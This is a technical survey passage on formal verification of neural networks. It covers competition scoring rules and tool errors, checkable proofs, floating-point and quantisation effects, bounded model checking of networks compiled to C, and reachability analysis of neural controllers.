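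A tolerance changes the property being checked. Suppose a network must satisfy y ≤ 0.25 and its largest output is exactly 0.25. A verifier can prove this true property. But with a tolerance of one millionth, an input with y = 0.25 also passes as a counterexample, so the organisers would penalise a correct proof. Without a tolerance, they may reject a genuine counterexample because of a rounding difference in the last digits.

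Under the compromise the organisers chose for 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers calculate its output with a fixed version of a standard program. If that output violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most one ten-thousandth, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Two tools can thus give opposite answers to the same instance and both get full points. Fixing the program's version makes the verdicts reproducible, but the program rounds, so its verdict on a borderline case may be wrong for exact real numbers.

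The next table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track under each rule, including counterexamples that were missing or failed the check.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
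| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

The tolerance raised the 2025 figures because it made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted more claimed proofs. It also moved nnenum ahead of NNV. α,β-CROWN solved the same 2,575 instances under both rules, but its score rose to the maximum of 1,600 with the tolerance, probably because another tool had outscored it on one benchmark with claims that the tolerance turned into errors. The tolerance turned 382 of SobolBox's claimed proofs into errors, far more than for any other tool.

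A tool can have a high number in the table without proving false properties. Agate's developer traced many of its failures to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On hundreds of instances, Agate correctly reported a violation but supplied an invalid input as the counterexample.

NeuralSAT's increase from 5 to 94 probably has a similar cause. The competition reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of the tool, and 86 of the 94 cases were on safeNLP. Inputs slightly outside the permitted range would explain them, since the earlier rules tolerated such inputs and the new rules do not. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have avoided the penalties, scored about 1,866 and finished third instead of fourth.

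### Proofs that nobody reruns

The organisers have no such check for a claimed proof, and count it as correct unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, α,β-CROWN earned points for 1,182 counterexamples, which anyone can rerun, and for 1,982 proofs accepted under this rule.

SobolBox can score well without proving anything. It samples inputs, searches for the lowest and highest outputs, and returns "proved" if none of the outputs it has found violates the property. The true range may be wider, so the method is unsound, as its developer states. In 2026 it still got the full 100 points on two benchmarks, with 79 claimed proofs in total. Those properties may well all be true, since sound tools reached the same verdicts, but the scoring gives a correct guess the same points as a proof.

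ACT's result on the vision transformers is harder to judge, because it may come from a better method for transformers or from errors that nobody could detect. ACT claimed 200 proofs, at least 77 more than any other tool. Nobody found a counterexample to them, but the benchmark's creators had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten wrong answers, and on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

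Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence of correctness when the tools share code. SuperSimple, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN all use the same library for bound propagation, so an error in that library could cause all three to report the same false property as verified.

### Benchmarks with known answers

One remedy is to build instances whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU does this with logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. In 2026, four tools answered all 100 instances correctly, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

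SoundnessBench, a benchmark from α,β-CROWN's developers, deliberately includes counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A tool that cannot find the counterexample may return "unknown" without penalty, but if it returns "proved", it is unsound, because a counterexample is known to exist.

| Tool | Proofs accepted | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
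| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the planted counterexamples, so they were hidden from that kind of attack as intended. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances, but one wrong answer put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53. The published totals don't show whether the wrong answers were false proofs or invalid counterexamples. A planted counterexample can expose an unsound tool, but a tool that passes may still fail on other networks.

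### Proofs that a second program can check

A more general solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a smaller, simpler program can check, as Marabou can. For a verifier that splits the problem into cases, the proof is a tree. Each branching point records a split, and each end point, or leaf, shows why its case contains no counterexample.

For linear inequalities, that reason can always be a list of multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is plainly false. For example, x ≥ 0.6 and 2x ≤ 0.8 contradict each other. Doubling the first gives 2x ≥ 1.2, and adding the second gives 1.2 ≤ 0.8, which is false. The verifier only has to record the multipliers 2 and 1.

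The earlier proof of y ≤ 0.25 for the two-neuron network (y = h1 − h2), which split only on h1, becomes a tree with two leaves:

| Leaf | Facts used | Consequence of a violation y > 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 active | h1 = x, h2 ≥ x | 0 ≥ y > 0.25 |
| h1 inactive | h1 = 0, h2 ≥ 0 | 0 ≥ y > 0.25 |

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each fact holds in its case, and that the sums lead to a contradiction. It does not search, and because it performs each calculation only once, it can use exact fractions, which would slow down the search that produced the proof. If rounding has made a multiplier too inaccurate, the check fails and the user learns that the proof is incomplete.

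The main drawback is the size of the proof. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for property 1 of ACAS Xu, which would give a tree with about 37,000 leaves. Each network has 305 weighted sums, including the outputs. With one multiplier per sum at every leaf, the proof would contain more than 11 million numbers, not counting those for the ReLU inequalities. Current tools need far fewer splits on these networks, but harder properties can still require millions of cases.

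Proof minimisation removes the parts of a proof that the checker does not need. A fact with a multiplier of 0 plays no part in the contradiction, so the verifier can leave it out, along with any intermediate result used only to establish it. Sometimes a whole split is unnecessary. If the verifier had split first on h2 and then on h1, the tree would have four leaves, but none of the contradictions would depend on the phase of h2, since h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x hold in both phases. Removing the h2 split leaves the two leaves in the table. Minimisation adds work for the verifier, which has to look for contradictions that use few facts.

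Merging neurons, as in the still untested scheme of Elboher and colleagues, can shorten a proof too. The checker then also has to confirm that the smaller network covers the original. This is easy for the simple kind of merging described earlier, because the checker only has to compare weights. The saving disappears if the merged network is too coarse and the verifier has to restore most of the original neurons.

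Software verification is further along in checking tools' answers. SV-COMP evaluates both verifiers and validators, which are programs that check the evidence behind another tool's answer. According to Beyer and Strejček, even a recently introduced format had one validator in 2026. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal. Marabou did not take part in 2025 or 2026. Even a perfect proof checker would not normally account for rounding in the program that runs the network.

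## Networks as C programs: bounded model checking

Most VNN-COMP tools prove properties of a network as a function on real numbers. The program that runs the network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits, and it rounds after almost every operation. So a property that holds for the function can fail for the program.

SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use instead of ReLU, is a simple example. Its formula is

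softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1),

and over the real numbers it never falls when x rises. Manino and colleagues give two floats for which the computed value does fall:

| x | Computed softsign(x) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286… | 0.93749994… |

The error comes from the denominator. Floats between 8 and 16 are about 0.00000095 apart, but those between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart. Adding 1 to the second input gives 16.00000286, which lies exactly halfway between two floats, and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the quotient is slightly too small.

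### Rounding errors against verified networks

A difference in the eighth decimal place matters only if the property holds by a similarly small margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can find such cases. They applied a complete verifier, based on a mixed-integer solver, to classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Starting from images that the verifier had barely accepted as robust, they looked for permitted changes that altered the label because of rounding. They succeeded in about a quarter of 320 attempts, and at least once with each of the five ways of running the network that they tried.

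Jia and Rinard chose borderline images, so ordinary ones would probably fail much less often. Manino and colleagues provide a rough check. They translated two VNN-COMP benchmarks into C and reran the known counterexamples to 208 false properties. For two of those properties, no known counterexample worked on the C program.

Jia and Rinard argue against compensating for rounding error by proving robustness for a slightly larger ε than necessary. Nothing guarantees that the extra margin exceeds the error, and whoever supplies the network can scale its outputs to make the error larger. Some abstraction-based tools add the worst possible rounding error to their bounds, but that error depends on the order in which the program adds numbers. With 32-bit floats, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. A C program fixes this order, but the file formats in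 which researchers exchange networks do not.

### From network to formula

Bounded model checkers for C need the network as source code. Manino and colleagues produce it with onnx2c and keras2c, two converters meant for microcontrollers, and put the network, the property and any library code into one file. The two-neuron network from the beginning, with the property y ≤ 0.25, becomes:

```
float x = nondet_float();
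assume(x >= -1 && x <= 1);
float h1 = x > 0 ? x : 0;
float h2 = x > 0 ? x : 0;
float y = h1 - h2;
assert(y <= 0.25);
```

The first line allows x to be any float, including infinity and NaN (the value for undefined results such as 0/0). The "assume" line then restricts x to the permitted range.

In a larger network, each weighted sum is a loop over the neuron's inputs. The checker unrolls it, as TACO does for tree routines, and gives every intermediate result its own name. For a neuron with three inputs, this gives:

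```
s1 = b  + w[0] * x[0]
s2 = s1 + w[1] * x[1]
s3 = s2 + w[2] * x[2]
h  = if s3 > 0 then s3 else 0
```

Each name now has a single value, so these lines can go into the solver's formula as equations, alongside the assumptions and the negated assertion.

Some simplification happens on the way. In an example from *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, a network has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and three ReLUs with the weighted sums

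a = 2x − 3y, b = x + 4y, f = 3x + y.

Interval analysis shows that a lies between −3 and 2, b between 0 and 5, and f between 0 and 4. The ReLUs for b and f never change their inputs, so the checker removes both and keeps only the one for a. This is bound propagation, which network verifiers also use.

The same study measured how much each simplification contributes. Without algebraic simplification of the formula, the checker ESBMC ran out of memory at 128 GB on every property. Adding intervals from a separate program analyser made some proofs up to 100 times as fast, but did not speed up the search for counterexamples. Program slicing helped only a little, probably because most neurons contribute to the output, which leaves little code to remove.

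### What one multiplication costs

A solver for real numbers treats a neuron's whole weighted sum as one linear equation. A bit-precise solver usually has to describe how the computer calculates each binary digit. To multiply two numbers with two binary digits each, a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, it needs these statements about the digits p₃p₂p₁p₀ of the result, where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true:

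```
p0 = a0 and b0
p1 = (a1 and b0) xor (a0 and b1)
c  = (a1 and b0) and (a0 and b1)
p2 = (a1 and b1) xor c
p3 = (a1 and b1) and c
```

Every digit of one number is paired with every digit of the other, which makes four pairs in this example and 24 × 24 = 576 for two floats. In a trained network the weight is a known constant, and each 0 among its digits removes 24 pairs. If half the digits are 0, the solver still has to add 12 shifted copies of the input, which takes 11 additions of at least 24 digits each. It also needs statements that describe how the computer rounds the product. Adding the product to the running sum requires more statements, for shifting one number until the binary points line up and for rounding again.

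An ACAS Xu network has 13,000 weights. At this rate, its multiplications alone require more than three million one-digit additions. A solver for real numbers represents the same network with 305 linear equations and 300 ReLUs.

The formula also loses the structure that makes case splitting effective. With floats, fixing the phase of every ReLU no longer leaves a linear program, because every rounding step remains and the solver has to reason about individual bits.

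### Why unrolling everything is complete

Every loop in a feed-forward network runs a fixed number of times, so the unrolled formula describes every run of the program, with no limit like the scope of a tree check. The number of possible inputs is also finite, because each float is one of 2³² bit patterns. A proof therefore covers every permitted input and accounts for rounding, and the method is complete given enough time and memory. The same is true of some recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, if the number of repetitions is fixed.

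The guarantee applies only to the C program and the arithmetic that the checker assumes, so it does not carry over to a graphics processor that adds in a different order. Library functions such as exp and tanh are another weak point, because the C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation. A checker without the library's source code has to assume what they return. CBMC usually allows any value, or any value within a reasonable range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. This abstraction can produce false alarms.

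### Eight verifiers on 912 programs

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well software verifiers handle such programs. They first posted the study in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. The benchmark has 912 tasks, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 tasks and fails in 462.

They knew most of the answers in advance. For functions of a single float, they tested every possible input. They built other networks so that the answer follows from the construction, for instance by encoding logic puzzles, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark. The exceptions are 125 properties from VNN-COMP that they count as true because network verifiers proved them over the real numbers.

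They ran the 2024 competition versions of eight tools, with 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. On average, a tool gave the correct answer on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%.

| Tool | Main method | Correct proofs | Correct violations | Wrong answers | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | bounded model checking | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | bounded model checking with k-induction | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
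| Pinaka | symbolic execution | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | automatic choice among CPAchecker's analyses | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | several analyses, many based on abstraction | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | abstraction refinement | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | k-induction combined with abstraction | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | exploring program states one by one | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

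The two bounded model checkers produced two thirds of all correct answers. This is only weak evidence against abstraction, because several of the other tools stopped at C features they did not support. CPAchecker, for example, gave an error on 318 tasks. Some of these errors came from memset, a standard routine for filling memory, which CPAchecker can handle only with an option that is off in its competition settings.

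CBMC solved 371 tasks, more than twice as many as ESBMC, but it also reported 121 violations that do not exist. Under the SV-COMP rules, which deduct 16 points for a false alarm, CBMC would have scored −1,499 and ESBMC 238. Manino and colleagues attribute most of CBMC's false alarms to its loose treatment of mathematical functions. When they added the source code of a standard mathematical library, the false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while the correct answers fell only from 371 to 354. The treatment of mathematical functions does not explain the 24 false alarms on logic-puzzle networks, which call no such functions.

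CBMC and ESBMC supply an input with each reported violation, so a user can detect a false alarm by rerunning the program on that input. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because they are false proofs. Nearly all the wrong answers, both false alarms and false proofs, came within the first few seconds.

### From single layers to whole networks

The next table shows how the results change as the programs grow. The last column is the average share of correct answers across all eight tools.

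| Category | Tasks | CBMC correct (wrong) | ESBMC correct | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 16% |
| Networks with limited slope | 108 | 55 (0) | 16 | 9.8% |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 7.6% |
| Approximations of a polynomial | 96 | 45 (0) | 6 | 6.6% |
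| Hopfield networks, which repair damaged patterns | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 (0) | 0 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 (0) | 0 | 0% |

The single layers have at most ten inputs. The reinforcement-learning networks, trained by trial and error for tasks such as docking a spacecraft, have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the verification tasks for these networks, and it answered 80 correctly, or 27% of the category. No tool solved a probability-density task, although those networks have layers of only 32 to 64 neurons, so size is not the only difficulty.

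ESBMC solved mainly small problems. For networks with limited slope, it solved 10 of the 18 tasks on those with fewer than 80 parameters and six tasks on larger ones, all six of them violations. It solved all the logic puzzles with five variables, four with eight variables and none with more. The network verifiers that solved every SAT ReLU instance in VNN-COMP 2026 handled up to 100 variables, but they used a simpler model of the arithmetic.

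The polynomial networks show how inefficient the bit-level search can be. Each network has one input, and the property covers an interval of width 0.1. Between 1 and 2, such an interval contains only about 840,000 floats, so a program could test every one. Manino and colleagues established the correct answers by testing every float from −2 to 3, yet ESBMC solved only 6 of the 96 tasks. Exhaustive testing becomes impractical with a few inputs, since two unrestricted floats already have 2⁶⁴ combinations.

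### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

All the researchers behind NeuroCodeBench 2.0 also work on ESBMC. They state that they made no changes to it for the study and treated it as an outside tool. The known answers limit the room for bias in the scoring, though not in the choice of tasks. They also ran older and newer versions of ESBMC on the benchmark, and the results do not flatter it:

| Version | Correct answers | False proofs | False alarms |
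|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from an error in ESBMC's k-induction, which made the tool declare many programs safe without a valid proof. Because about half the properties are true, many of these verdicts were correct by luck. The developers noticed the error only when an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023. The 2026 version solves about as many tasks as the one from 2018, but without the 83 wrong answers. ESBMC has become more reliable on this kind of code, but it can't verify larger networks than it could in 2018.

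### Fixed-point networks

Small devices often use quantised networks, which store numbers with fewer digits to save memory and energy. Some use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of binary digits after the point. With six such digits, every value is a multiple of 1/64.

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* gives an example in which this changes the answer. The network is

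f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2 · x1 − 3 · x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4 · x2),

and its output must be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). Over the real numbers it is 2.745, so the property holds. With six digits after the point it is about 2.69, which violates the property. That result assumes the program cuts off the remaining digits of the inputs. If it rounded them to the nearest multiple of 1/64 instead, they would become 0.75 and 0.5, the output would be 2.75, and the property would hold again.

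The researchers used ESBMC to verify two small classifiers at every word length up to 32 bits. One has seven hidden neurons and identifies species of iris from four measurements. One of its robustness properties holds at 6 and 8 bits, fails at 7, 9, 10 and 11, and holds at every length from 12 to 32. All the iris properties hold at 6 bits, but this means little because the network computes with whole numbers at that length. The verification results for both networks were mostly stable from about 12 to 14 bits upwards. Verification time rose with word length up to about 15 bits and showed no clear trend beyond that.

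Both networks use smooth activation functions, which the researchers replaced with lookup tables. Checking with one-decimal tables produced a counterexample that disappeared with two-decimal tables. With three decimal places, 66 of 156 checks did not finish. The proofs therefore apply to the networks with tables, and the researchers acknowledge that a table could lead to a wrong verdict on the original network.

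### A direct comparison with network verifiers

The study also compared ESBMC with Marabou and with Neurify, a tool based on symbolic intervals, on property 1 of ACAS Xu for all 45 networks. ESBMC and Neurify proved the property for every network, while Marabou timed out on 13. Neurify was usually faster when it could use up to 22 processors. When the researchers restricted it to one thread, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the 45 networks.

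This looks much better than ESBMC's results on NeuroCodeBench, where it solved none of the 296 reinforcement-learning tasks. The choice of arithmetic probably explains much of the difference. Marabou and Neurify verified the original networks over the real numbers, while ESBMC verified 32-bit fixed-point versions. The researchers needed 28 bits before the binary point to prevent overflow, which left four after it. All weights thus became multiples of 1/16, and a weight of 0.03 became 0. If the inputs were scaled to between 0 and 1, as the researchers describe for their method in general, each could take only 17 values. Five inputs would then have about 1.4 million combinations, few enough to test one by one.

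ESBMC's proofs may be correct for these coarse networks, but they do not show that it could match Neurify on networks precise enough to fly an aircraft. The researchers could not compare ESBMC with other verifiers for quantised networks because none came with code reliable enough to repeat the experiments.

### Integer networks and exact sums

Many quantised networks use integers instead, with a scale factor s that converts them back to real values. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.374 becomes the integer 37, which stands for 0.37. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks to avoid rounding attacks, because the verifier and the running program can then compute exactly the same results.

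Integers also make the solver's formula smaller. Multiplying two 8-bit integers involves 64 pairs of digits, compared with 576 for floats. Adding the products requires no alignment or rounding, and a 32-bit total can hold more than 100,000 of them before it overflows. The program rounds only when it scales the total back to 8 bits for the next layer. Because the sums are exact, a checker can also rearrange their terms safely, whereas rearranging a sum of floats could change the result. ESBMC relies on this rearrangement to keep its formulas small.

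*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) extends exact integer sums to much larger models. It describes how to run transformers with 64-bit totals that hold each weighted sum exactly and a fixed rule for every rounding step. The method is meant to produce identical results on different machines, not to prove input-output properties, but such a program would give a model checker a precise definition of the computation.

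Some theoretical work had suggested that quantisation makes verification harder. A 2021 result showed that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) argues that many readers misunderstood this result, which concerns properties that can refer to individual bits and treats the precision as part of the problem. The paper proves that verifying a network with fixed precision is NP-complete, as it is over the real numbers. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is a short list of fixed-width numbers that anyone can check by running the network. The quantised problem is harder for graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by links (*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, 2025).

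Integer arithmetic suits the methods of network verifiers as well as bounded model checking. An exact integer sum is still a linear expression, so these methods apply to it once they account for one rounding step per neuron. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) studies quantisation error using zonotopes, the abstraction behind PyRAT and CORA. If such an analysis shows that quantisation changes an output by at most 0.01 for any permitted input, then a proof that the original network's output stays below 0.24 also proves that the quantised network's output stays below 0.25. This proof doesn't require encoding the arithmetic bit by bit.

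## Controllers in a loop: checking many steps

The ACAS Xu properties each concern a single advisory. In flight, a collision avoidance network runs repeatedly, and each advisory changes the network's next input, so whether two aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories.

A cart on a rail is a simple example of such a loop. The network reads the cart's position x, and its output u is the distance the cart moves before the next reading:

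u = 0.5 · ReLU(−x) − 0.5 · ReLU(x).

At most one of the two ReLUs is active, and in every case u = −x/2, so each step halves the cart's distance from the centre. The cart starts between −1 and 1 and must stay within 2 of the centre.

### One copy of the network for each step

Bounded model checking unrolls the steps as it unrolls the loops of a C program. For three steps, the formula is:

```
−1 ≤ x0 ≤ 1
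and x1 = x0 + 0.5 · ReLU(−x0) − 0.5 · ReLU(x0)
and x2 = x1 + 0.5 · ReLU(−x1) − 0.5 · ReLU(x1)
and x3 = x2 + 0.5 · ReLU(−x2) − 0.5 · ReLU(x2)
and (|x1| > 2 or |x2| > 2 or |x3| > 2)
```

A solution would be a run that breaks the rule within three steps. This formula has none, which proves nothing about the fourth step.

The formula for k steps has 2k ReLUs and 4ᵏ possible combinations of phases. Formulas for realistic controllers grow faster. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, uses nine networks with 100 ReLUs each, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. Ten steps with a known sequence of advisories need ten network copies, or 1,000 ReLUs. If the sequence is unknown, the formula needs one network for the first step and all nine for each later step, for a total of 82 copies and 8,200 ReLUs. After most advisories the pilot may choose among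 three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices.

### Network verifiers inside the loop

Some controllers also have a memory. A recurrent network keeps a list of hidden values h and updates it at every step from the new input x:

hₜ = ReLU(W · hₜ₋₁ + V · xₜ).

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) turns n steps of such a network into a feed-forward network with n hidden layers and proves that both give the same output on every input sequence of length n. One of its two constructions multiplies all the inputs by V at the start and carries the results forward until a layer needs them. The other carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one when a layer needs it. With three hidden values and four inputs of two numbers each, the hidden layers have 30 nodes in the first construction and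 24 in the second. In each, only 12 nodes compute hidden values, and the rest pass numbers along.

The unrolled network, the environment and the negated property become one mixed-integer problem, with a true/false variable for whether each ReLU is active. Each property covers a fixed number of steps. For example, a property might require a cart on a track of length 100 to be within 10 of the start after five steps. The method is sound and complete for such properties, provided that linear constraints describe the environment exactly.

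In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applied bounded model checking to three learned controllers from computer networking: Aurora, which sets how fast a sender transmits data over the Internet; Pensieve, which streams video; and DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to machines. They chose these controllers because the networks are of moderate size and their inputs are meaningful enough to state what the controller should do.

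Aurora's input contains statistics on its last few decisions, such as the share of packets lost after each one. At every step, the oldest statistics drop out and new ones come in. If the input covers five decisions, a run of three states involves seven sets of statistics instead of 15, because the copies of the network share most of their inputs.

One property is that Aurora should not lower its rate when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues allow any starting state, so a single copy of the network is enough to check this. Another is that Aurora must eventually raise its rate if excellent conditions persist. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. A finite run alone cannot refute it, because the rate could still rise later.

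Their first tool, whiRL 1.0, found violations of desired properties, but it could prove properties of practical interest only under very strong assumptions, such as every run ending after a few steps.

### When k steps are enough for all steps

Its successor, whiRL 2.0, adds k-induction, which ESBMC uses for loops in software. Besides the bounded check, a proof needs an induction step showing that any k consecutive good states, starting anywhere, are followed by another good state. Suppose the cart reacts late, so that its position two steps from now is half its current one. A state then consists of the current position and the next one, which is already fixed. With k = 1, the induction step fails because the solver can choose a current position of 0 and a next position of 5, which gives a good state followed by a bad one. No real run reaches this state, but the query does not exclude it.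 With k = 2, both positions must be within 2 of the centre. The third is half the first and therefore at most 1 from the centre, so the proof succeeds.

For Aurora's liveness property, the solver looks for k consecutive states with excellent conditions in which the rate never rises. If no such sequence exists, Aurora raises its rate at least once in every k steps for as long as the conditions last. If one does exist, the result is inconclusive and the user has to try a larger k, which adds another copy of the network. Amir and colleagues report proofs for all three systems and say that, to their knowledge, earlier tools could not produce them.

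The induction step can fail for every k, because some systems have unreachable states that stay good for arbitrarily long before turning bad. No other algorithm can settle every case either. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves that it is undecidable whether a ReLU controller in an unpredictable environment can ever reach a given set of states. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but it is still at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Tools can still prove some properties that have no time limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) presents a method that accepts properties with or without a time limit for systems of several agents with memory.

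### Following a set of states

The abstraction-based alternative starts with the set of all permitted starting states, computes a set that contains every state reachable one step later, and repeats this for each further step, without building a growing formula. Each step takes roughly the same time, but each also introduces error, and the errors accumulate.

Suppose the cart starts with x in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis puts both ReLUs in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the new position x + u in [−1.5, 1.5]. Intervals lose the fact that the cart moves left exactly when it is on the right, so the computed range grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, although the true range halves. A zonotope keeps the link between u and x, so the computed range shrinks by a quarter at each step, even if the tool reduces its result to an interval after every step.

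| Step | True largest distance | Limit from zonotopes | Limit from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 57.7 |

Interval analysis raises a false alarm at the second step. Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces delays the alarm, but each piece still grows 50% wider at every step, so a 10-step proof needs 29 pieces and a 20-step proof needs 1,663.

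### ARCH-COMP 2026

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four tools of this kind on 12 benchmarks. In most of the benchmarks, a network reads the state of a physical system at regular intervals and holds its command until the next reading, while differential equations describe the motion in between. The tools therefore have to enclose the motion as well as the network's output. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines the linear bounds of CROWN with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

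The table gives some of the results for three of the tools, with times in seconds. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, safe distance | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle, reaching a target | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot and obstacle, standard training | 6 s | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
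| Robot and obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | 20 | not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor, reaching a set height | 5 s | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Airplane (property violated) | 2 s | 20 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | not proved | – | not proved |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | 500 | smaller start only | not proved | – |

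The proofs cover seconds of operation, and the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six uncertain starting ranges to a hundredth of its width.

Two benchmarks remain unsolved in their full form. Spacecraft docking has a simple network and simple dynamics, but the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, which makes the property nonlinear. In the pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that error builds up over so many steps. CORA succeeded on a reduced version of the pole benchmark after cutting each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

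The two robot controllers have the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The robust one was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the other. As with image classifiers, training a network to be verifiable can matter more than the choice of tool.

VerticalCAS is also among the benchmarks, but the tools that attempted it fixed one rule for choosing the pilot's acceleration instead of covering every choice. If the pilot always takes the middle value, the property holds for two of the four starting climb rates and fails for the other two. It holds for only one if the pilot always takes the value that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. This second rule may still miss the worst case, because a choice that looks harmless now could lead to a worse advisory later.

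The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, it found a violation of a property that the other three tools proved. Both results may be correct, since they apply to different models of the same system.

The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach took 14 minutes for the double pendulum instead of 40.

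### Programs that call a network

In these benchmarks, a few equations describe the network's surroundings, but in practice the surroundings often include ordinary code with branches, lookup tables and exceptions. In 2021, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues analysed such a mixed system in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*. Their test case, Racetrack, is a C program of about 400 lines that steers a vehicle across a grid to a goal without hitting an obstacle. The program loops up to 50 times, each time calling a network with 14 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer to choose one of nine accelerations.

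Analysing the program or the network alone achieves little. If the program analysis allows for any network output, it cannot rule out a crash, and if the network analysis allows for any input, it covers inputs that the program never produces. Christakis and colleagues therefore connected two existing tools, the program analyser Crab and a network analyser. When Crab reaches the call to the network, it passes the possible inputs to the network analyser and continues with the possible outputs it gets back.

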